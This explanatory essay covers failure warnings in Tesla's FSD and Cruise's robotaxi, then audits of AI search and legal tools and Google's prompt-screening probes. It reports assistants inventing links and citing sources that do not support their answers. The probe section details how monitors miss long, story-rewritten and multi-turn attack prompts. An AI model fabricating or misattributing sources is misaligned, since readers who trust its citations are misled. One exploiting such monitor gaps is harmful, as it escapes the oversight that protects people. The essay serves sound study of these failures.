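NHTSA began investigating Tesla's FSD over four crashes and had identified nine by March 2026. One person was injured and another died, a pedestrian according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or did not alert the driver, until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar surroundings where FSD again did not detect the conditions or did not alert the driver in time. In each of these further crashes, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

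Tesla started work on an improved degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, a day after it reported the fatal crash and seven months after the crash happened. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update, if installed at the time, "may have affected" three of the nine crashes. This is a weak claim because an earlier alert could affect a crash without preventing it.

Three in nine is also a poor estimate of how often the update works. Even if the nine were a random sample of dangerous situations, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 7% to 70%. But the existing system had failed in all nine, so the update might do better in easier situations. On the other hand, Tesla made some of its changes in response to known crashes, which could make the update look better on those crashes than it would on new ones.

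In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, often the last step before a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2,410,002. Its opening summary, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), adds six recent incidents that may be related and extends the agency's concern to the updated system.

Tesla also said in an April 2025 earnings call that a "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the degradation that glare causes. NHTSA did not know in March which cars had the update. Even if the capability works as described, the cars would still need a warning for fog and dust, which scatter light before it reaches the lens.

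### How much time an alert leaves

Suppose a car is travelling at v metres per second towards a stopped vehicle. The driver takes r seconds to react, and the brakes then reduce the speed by a metres per second every second. The car covers vr metres before braking and v²/(2a) metres while braking. Dividing the total by v gives the latest useful moment for an alert, in seconds before the car would reach the vehicle at its original speed:

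t = r + v/(2a)

A driver travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph), who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7.5 metres per second squared, needs 3.5 seconds of warning to stop before hitting a stationary obstacle, measured at the car's initial speed. A distracted driver who takes 3 seconds to react needs 5 seconds of warning. If the alert comes one second before impact, neither driver will have time to brake.

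A visibility alert can come much earlier than a collision alert because the cameras may lose their view well before any hazard is near. If glare begins 8 seconds before the car would reach the stopped vehicle, the software can take up to 4.5 seconds to recognize the glare and alert the first driver. Fog is harder to handle because it can block the driver's view too. Stopping at this speed takes 105 metres, so a driver who can see only 60 metres will see the stopped vehicle too late to stop. The alert helps only if it makes the driver slow down beforehand.

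NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter dated 2 July 2026, asks Tesla to break this time into four intervals: from when an obscurity comes into view to when the system recognizes it, from recognition to the decision whether to stay engaged, from first detection to any alert, and from alert to disengagement. The breakdown would show what needs repair. Slow recognition would call for better detection, while a long gap between recognition and alert would mean that the system had information that the driver lacked.

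For each crash, NHTSA also asks how long before impact the last visibility alert came and how many alerts were visual, visual and audible, or "non-driver facing". A non-driver-facing alert before a crash would be a clear example of a system detecting a fault without signalling it to the driver, who could act, but the request does not show that this happened.

### The form of the alert

In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA wants to know why, and wants any studies of how the change affected drivers. Without the chime, only a driver looking at the screen can notice the alert. But the change can't explain every failure, because the fatal crash happened earlier, in November 2023.

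A manufacturer might soften an alert because frequent false alarms annoy drivers and teach them to ignore it. Braking for hazards that are not there causes the same problem. NHTSA asks what Tesla did to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether real cases went undetected as a result. It also asks for the thresholds and error counts of two classifiers, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that on the day of the letter, the agency closed a separate investigation of 695,000 Teslas over unexpected slowing, citing a low demonstrated hazard. That finding makes it harder to justify accepting missed warnings in exchange for fewer false ones.

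Tesla holds that the driver is responsible throughout. At an April 2024 briefing, described in an email attached to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), Tesla emphasized its messages that the car is not autonomous and that drivers must stay vigilant and in full control. On this view the alert is only a backup, since an attentive driver can see the fog. NHTSA answered that Tesla's social media posts conflicted with those messages. In its 2026 letter, NHTSA lists 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk, including "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions", and asks whether each implies more capability than the system has.

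Even an attentive driver who sees glare or fog cannot see how well the cameras are working in it, a problem that Tesla's position does not address. Someone who has watched FSD drive through haze many times may take the absence of an alert to mean that it is working this time too, which is a form of over-reliance. NHTSA says the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions were impairing FSD or that they had to intervene.

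The car's screen could offer another cue, because it displays the car's surroundings as FSD perceives them. A vehicle that is visible through the windscreen but missing from the screen would reveal the failure even if the degradation system had missed it. NHTSA has asked for recreations of what the screen would have shown before each crash. But a driver has to look away from the road to make the comparison, which is risky in fog.

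The definition of the alleged defect changed during the inquiry. In the 2024 letter, it was FSD's failure to fully detect or respond appropriately to reduced visibility. In the 2026 letter, it is the degradation system's failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver. A car that drove poorly in fog but gave the driver enough notice would have only the first defect.

### A robotaxi that misjudged its own collision

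A car can also misjudge its state when its cameras are working. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a unit of General Motors. Smart Cities Dive reports that the taxi struck her at 18.6 mph, then moved to the side of the road at up to 7.7 mph, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

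Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the taxi had accurately detected and tracked the pedestrian and the other car before the impact. It then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so it pulled over when it should have stayed where it was. Carrier Management (2024) lists three errors behind the decision to pull over: the taxi did not detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the taxi had hit her, and was wrong about its own position.

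The taxi's sensors had recorded the evidence it needed, unlike a camera blinded by glare. Electrek (2024) reports that the woman's feet and lower legs were visible in the left side camera from the impact to the final stop, and that the software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. A person watching that camera's feed would have known that the taxi must not move.

A simple outside rule might also have helped. Kang and colleagues' programs raised a warning when a car vanished from a video for one frame, and a similar program could order a stop when a tracked pedestrian vanishes at the moment of a collision. Because people do not disappear, the rule would not need a correct account of the collision. It would sometimes stop a taxi needlessly, but that would usually do little harm compared with dragging someone.

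The public account depends heavily on Cruise. Koopman (2024), an academic analysis of the crash, draws mainly on the law firm's and Exponent's reports. Cruise commissioned both, and the technical report is redacted. Cruise acknowledges that California suspended its driverless permits partly because, according to the state, the company had failed to disclose the dragging in a meeting the morning after the crash.

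### What crash files leave out

Crash files can show that a warning failed, the order of events and how late the alert came, but not how often warnings work, because a driver who gets a timely alert and slows down usually doesn't crash. The table compares two invented warning systems, each facing 1,000 situations where the cameras miss a hazard. In this example, drivers who get a timely warning always avoid a crash.

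| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Timely warning | 900 | 100 |
| No timely warning | 100 | 900 |
| Driver notices the hazard without a warning | 91 | 891 |
| Crash | 9 | 9 |

A system that catches 90% of failures and one that catches only 10% could each leave nine crash files, all showing a failed warning, if the second system's drivers are more alert. The files don't show how often each system's warnings work because they omit failures that didn't end in a crash. It is also unsafe to infer from Tesla's crashes how strongly warning failures correlate with failures to detect vehicles, because a crash is most likely when both fail.

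The files are also incomplete. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented a uniform search for relevant crashes, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Markey, a crash can destroy the equipment that transmits data to Tesla, so the automated reports may miss some of the most serious cases. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes federal filings in which redactions limit what the public can learn.

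Similar gaps exist beyond Tesla. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated two fatal crashes in which Fords using BlueCruise, a hands-free driving system, hit stationary vehicles. The NTSB (2026) reports that neither the drivers nor the system braked or steered in the recorded moments before impact. It also criticizes the lack of federal data-recording requirements and manufacturers' poor awareness of crashes involving their systems. The NTSB has called for rules on crash recording and automatic crash notification.

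More complete crash records would still omit the cases in which a warning prevented a crash. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the miles driven each month in each mode, which could give a crash rate but not a warning rate. Measuring the warning's sensitivity requires a sample of ordinary drives and an independent check of when the cameras could not see, such as a review of the video or a comparison with another sensor. The classifier error counts that NHTSA requested come closer to measuring sensitivity, but their value depends on how Tesla chose and labelled its test cases.

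Tesla's answers on those counts were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those on alert design, the details of each crash and the radar document. As of early December, NHTSA does not appear to have published the answers, announced a recall or closed the case.

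## Audits of deployed language-model products

Unlike a driver responding to an alert, someone reading a chatbot's answer usually has time to check it. Many chatbots now search the web and attach links that readers can use to check the answers. Auditors have tested whether those links are sound and how often answers with links are wrong.

### How an answer gets its links

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) describes the two steps of a search-backed assistant. In retrieval, a program searches the web or a database and selects documents. In generation, the program puts their text into the model's prompt along with the user's question, and the model writes an answer.

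The links come from the second step. *CITECHOICE* (2026) imitated a commercial search product by instructing the model to answer only from the supplied documents and to attach a document's identifier to every factual sentence. The model generates these identifiers as it generates the rest of its text, and software can then turn them into links.

A citation is part of the model's output, not a record of how the model reached its answer. The cited page may not exist, may not support the sentence, or may support it without having influenced the answer. A program can check whether the page exists, and a reader can check whether it supports the sentence, but checking whether it influenced the answer requires rerunning the model.

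### Links to pages that never existed

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested about 23,000 links from ten products and models released in 2024 and 2025. It counted a link as invented if it was dead and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web, had no copy of the page. Between 3% and 13% of links were invented, depending on the model. The paper calls these rates lower bounds, but they could be too high, because a dead link to a real page that the archive never saved would also count as invented.

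Gemini 2.5 Pro's "deep research" mode, which searches repeatedly and writes a long report, had the highest rate of invented links, at 13.3%. It gave about 113 links per question, so a typical report had around 15 invented ones. Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent links more often than ordinary search assistants, at 10.7% against 4.8%, but that gap comes entirely from Google's product. OpenAI's deep research agent invented 3.5% of its links, a lower rate than six of the eight ordinary assistants.

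Dead links are also a clue to how a product makes its citations. A product that retrieves pages will sometimes cite one that has since gone offline. Four OpenAI models together cited roughly 110 dead links, and the archive had no record of any of those pages. This suggests that the models were writing plausible addresses rather than taking them from search results, though the researchers could not see inside the products to confirm it.

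Rao and colleagues then gave three models a tool for checking their own links. Dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures somewhat overstate the improvement. The paper also classes 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final links as probably invented, which cannot be right if only 0.6% were dead, and the tool could not classify another 20%. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had rejected, and 48 invented links survived up to 14 rounds of correction.

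### Whether the page supports the sentence

An AI-written answer can link to a real page that doesn't support it. *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes an audit of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. The AI company Oumi ran the audit for the *New York Times*, using short factual questions from SimpleQA. One language model compared each overview with the known answer, and another compared every claim with the cited text. Of 1,609 overviews written by Gemini 3, about 91% gave the right answer, but only 39% were both right and fully supported by their sources.

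Missing support is therefore a poor sign that an answer is wrong. About 137 overviews were wrong, while 842 correct ones contained at least one unsupported claim. Even if every wrong overview also contained one, only 14% of the overviews with unsupported claims would be wrong. Among individual claims, about half of those in wrong overviews lacked support, compared with about a third in correct ones. As a yes-or-no flag for a wrong overview, an unsupported claim would therefore have an AUROC of roughly 0.59.

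The flag may work better than that. Oumi counted an overview as correct if it answered the main question, so some of the unsupported extra claims in "correct" overviews could be false. The audit also compared each claim only with the passages Google had linked to, and support may have been elsewhere on the page.

Accuracy can also rise while support falls. On 158 questions for which Oumi had overviews from both Gemini 2 and Gemini 3, the share of correct answers rose from 89% to 94%. The share that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%, so someone judging the product by its citations would have thought it was getting worse.

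The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports Google's objections that SimpleQA contains errors and does not reflect what people search for. SimpleQA's questions are also deliberately hard, so the error rate on everyday searches is probably lower. Google warns users under every overview that "AI responses may include mistakes". Because this notice is always the same, it is no better than the X-ray model's constant 0.97 at showing which answers are wrong.

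Citations can still expose an error to someone who opens them. The Decoder describes a case in which Google linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame's website, which lists the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but claimed that there was no record of his induction.

### News answers

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, compared four assistants on accuracy and sourcing. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 standard questions to the free versions in May and June 2025. They reviewed 2,709 answers and found a significant problem in 45% of them.

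| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

The worst assistant had sourcing problems almost five times as often as the best, but every assistant had significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of its answers. A user who chose an assistant for its better citations would have gained very little accuracy.

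Gemini's result may be partly due to the wording of the questions. Each question began with a request to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, and Gemini often attributed claims to that broadcaster without a supporting link. The broadcasters also have an interest in the outcome, since they want AI companies to credit them properly. But some faults do not depend on anyone's judgement. For example, Copilot told the Dutch broadcaster NOS that Francis was the current pope and, in the same answer, gave the date of his death.

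The Finnish broadcaster Yle described many of the references as "ceremonial citations", added to suggest thorough research but not supporting the claims. Perplexity gave the Belgian broadcaster VRT nine sources for an answer about renaming the Gulf of Mexico, but used only three. The rest included articles on first-class train seats and a 2012 mumps outbreak. Invented links can mislead even readers who check them. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK pointed out that when a made-up link to its site fails, people may think it has quietly removed an article.

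The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), although about a fifth of their answers had serious accuracy problems. The EBU also quotes NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites and found that chatbots failed to respond to 31% of its questions in August 2024 but responded to all of them in August 2025. NewsGuard links the change to web search. If that is right, web search removed refusals as a warning to users but added citations, which can also warn them.

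In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% about six months later.

#### Sources that support a misleading answer

By 2026, several audits were examining the reliability of cited sources, which can be poor even when the links work and support the answer. NewsGuard asked seven chatbots about the US midterm elections and collected 168 answers. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the answers cited at least one partisan site made to look like a local newspaper, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. These citations named their sources correctly, but a voter would also have needed to know who ran the sites. NewsGuard sells labels that supply this information, so it has a commercial interest in the finding.

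*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports a test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard that used false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots.

One possible reason for the better results is that the chatbots could find published debunkings. But a published correction does not always help. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several models about fake images and false claims circulating online. Models repeated misinformation both before and after the charity published its own articles on the subject.

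### Invented cases and misread ones

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer filed a brief with cases that ChatGPT had made up, and the court imposed sanctions. Invented cases should be among the easiest errors to catch, because a lawyer can look them up. Magesh and colleagues note that many similar incidents followed. By May 2024, more than 25 US federal judges had ordered lawyers to disclose or limit their use of AI.

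These filings are good evidence that people skip even simple checks, including people with a professional duty to do them. They do not show how often this happens, because a lawyer who finds an invented case and deletes it leaves no public record. Someone else may also catch the error. Rao and colleagues mention a paper, co-authored by researchers at Tsinghua University, that was withdrawn from a machine-learning conference after reviewers noticed AI-generated references.

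Legal publishers offered search-backed tools as the remedy for hallucination. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", which is accurate only in that the links lead to real documents. Magesh and colleagues tested three such tools between March and May 2024 with 202 preregistered questions and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false or cited a source that did not support it, and as incomplete if it was a refusal or was correct but lacked the necessary citations.

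| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The last column, calculated from the others, shows that a tool that looks cautious is not necessarily more reliable when it does answer. Ask Practical Law AI gave the most incomplete answers, and nearly half of its complete ones were hallucinated. It searches only a library of articles by the publisher's own lawyers, so it probably gave incomplete answers when the library had nothing suitable, not when it was about to make a mistake. These figures are for 2024 products, and LexisNexis released a new version soon after the test.

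A quick look at the citation would not reveal many of the errors. Westlaw's tool cited a real Supreme Court case, *Robers v. United States*, as support for the opposite of what the court had decided. A lawyer would have to read the case to notice this. Magesh and colleagues argue that this makes such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases.

Westlaw's database puts a red flag on cases that are no longer good law on some point. Its AI tool several times stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool wrote the statement first, then added citations and suppressed any to a flagged case. If they are right, the system had a useful warning, but lawyers saw neither the warning nor the citation they needed to check the rule.

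### Whether the source drove the answer

A citation added after a sentence was written cannot have influenced that sentence, even if it supports every word. This matters when the citation is supposed to show where the answer came from. Suppose a model answers with an outdated drug dose learned in training, and the product then finds an old web page that gives the same dose. Removing the page from the search results would not change the answer, even though the page looks like the origin of the error.

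Researchers can test what a model relied on by changing the documents and running it again, much as they can delete a professor's hint from a prompt. *CITECHOICE* applies this approach to AI search by replaying the answering step without telling the model that anyone is comparing documents. It finds that a document's presentation affects how much citation credit the document receives, so citations are an unreliable guide to which facts the model relied on.

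Tracing an answer is even harder when several models pass notes to one another. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examined three deep research systems and labelled each sentence at every stage for faithfulness and citation accuracy. In two of the systems, made-up content was the main problem early on, and citation errors became more prominent later. In the third, Nvidia's AI-Q, made-up content was the main problem throughout. A final report can therefore be wrong because it faithfully quotes an earlier note that contains an error.

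### Probes that screen live traffic

Some products also contain monitors that users never see. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect prompts asking for help with cyber-attacks. The work informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini. A probe reuses activations that the model computes anyway, so it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model read each prompt.

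The main difficulty was that live prompts can be far longer than the training examples. The table shows error rates for four probes trained only on shorter prompts and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the prompts as text.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
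| Attention probe, highest short window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Highest single-token scores (20 heads) | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The linear probe failed because it averages its score over the whole prompt. Suppose the 50 tokens of a harmful request score 4 each and all other tokens score −1. With 50 other tokens, the average is 1.5, but with 900,000 it is almost exactly −1. Kramár and colleagues' preferred design instead averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest window, so surrounding text cannot lower the request's score. A probe that took the highest single-token scores flagged most of the harmless long prompts, because a harmless token is more likely to score highly somewhere among hundreds of thousands.

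Training on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much. The better design did not prevent failures when the input changed in other ways. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as stories, the preferred probe missed 42% and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. When attacks emerged gradually over several turns of conversation, the probe missed 26% and Flash missed 14%. Experts or models wrote these attacks for the tests, so the rates on real attackers' prompts could differ.

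Real attacks are also rare, which makes false alarms the larger practical concern. The preferred probe flagged 0.7% of short, ordinary prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, the probe would raise about 70 or slightly more false alarms for each attack it caught. Kramár and colleagues therefore combined the probe with a language model that reads only the prompts for which the probe's score is inconclusive. The combination had a lower measured error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though these estimates are highly uncertain.

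Sparse autoencoders have also been used in production. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes how Goodfire, an interpretability company, built a detector of personal data in 2025 for the AI agents of Rakuten, a Japanese internet company. The detector is a probe on autoencoder features, and Rakuten uses it to filter out personal details before other software processes the text. Goodfire trained the probe on synthetic data, and it generalized to real data much better than other kinds of probe did.

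That result is an exception to the research in which autoencoder features seldom beat plain probes, and it concerns the situation in which monitors tend to fail. However, it is a vendor's account of its own product. Goodfire reports that the probes perform comparably to a language-model judge and cost 15 to 500 times less.

Both monitors detect a category of content that someone defined in advance and illustrated with examples. They don't detect errors. Google's probe takes only the user's prompt as input, so it can't detect a mistake in the answer, and Rakuten's wouldn't flag a false statement that contained no personal data. Obeso and colleagues' probe for invented names is closer to an error detector, but when they used it to make a model decline to answer, they judged it too unreliable for production.

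### What an outside audit cannot see

Outside auditors have to work from what a product displays. Oumi repeated a search several times if no Google overview appeared, and it analysed only overviews with citations it could match to passages on the page. The main analysis covers 1,609 of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. Google may have withheld some of the missing overviews because its software classified them as unreliable, which would be abstention, but an auditor cannot distinguish this from a technical failure.

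Withheld answers could change an auditor's verdict on a product. Suppose a product prepares 1,000 answers and displays 600, of which 54 are wrong. An auditor who sees only the displayed answers will find an error rate of 9%, however many of the 400 withheld answers were wrong. If 200 of them were wrong, the product caught 79% of its errors. If only 20 were wrong, it caught 27% and withheld 380 good answers for little benefit.

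Auditors also can't see all the text a model used. Webb acknowledges that Gemini may have used text that Google did not list as a source, so a claim that looks invented may have come from there. Companies can also refuse auditors access to a product. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, turned down three requests from Magesh and colleagues and let them test its AI-Assisted Research tool only after they had released their first results.

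Production monitors are even more hidden, because a user whose prompt passes gets no sign that a probe scored it. The developer could use its logs to count how many prompts and answers a monitor blocked. Someone would also have to review random samples of blocked and unblocked cases to estimate how many blocks were mistakes and how many errors got through.
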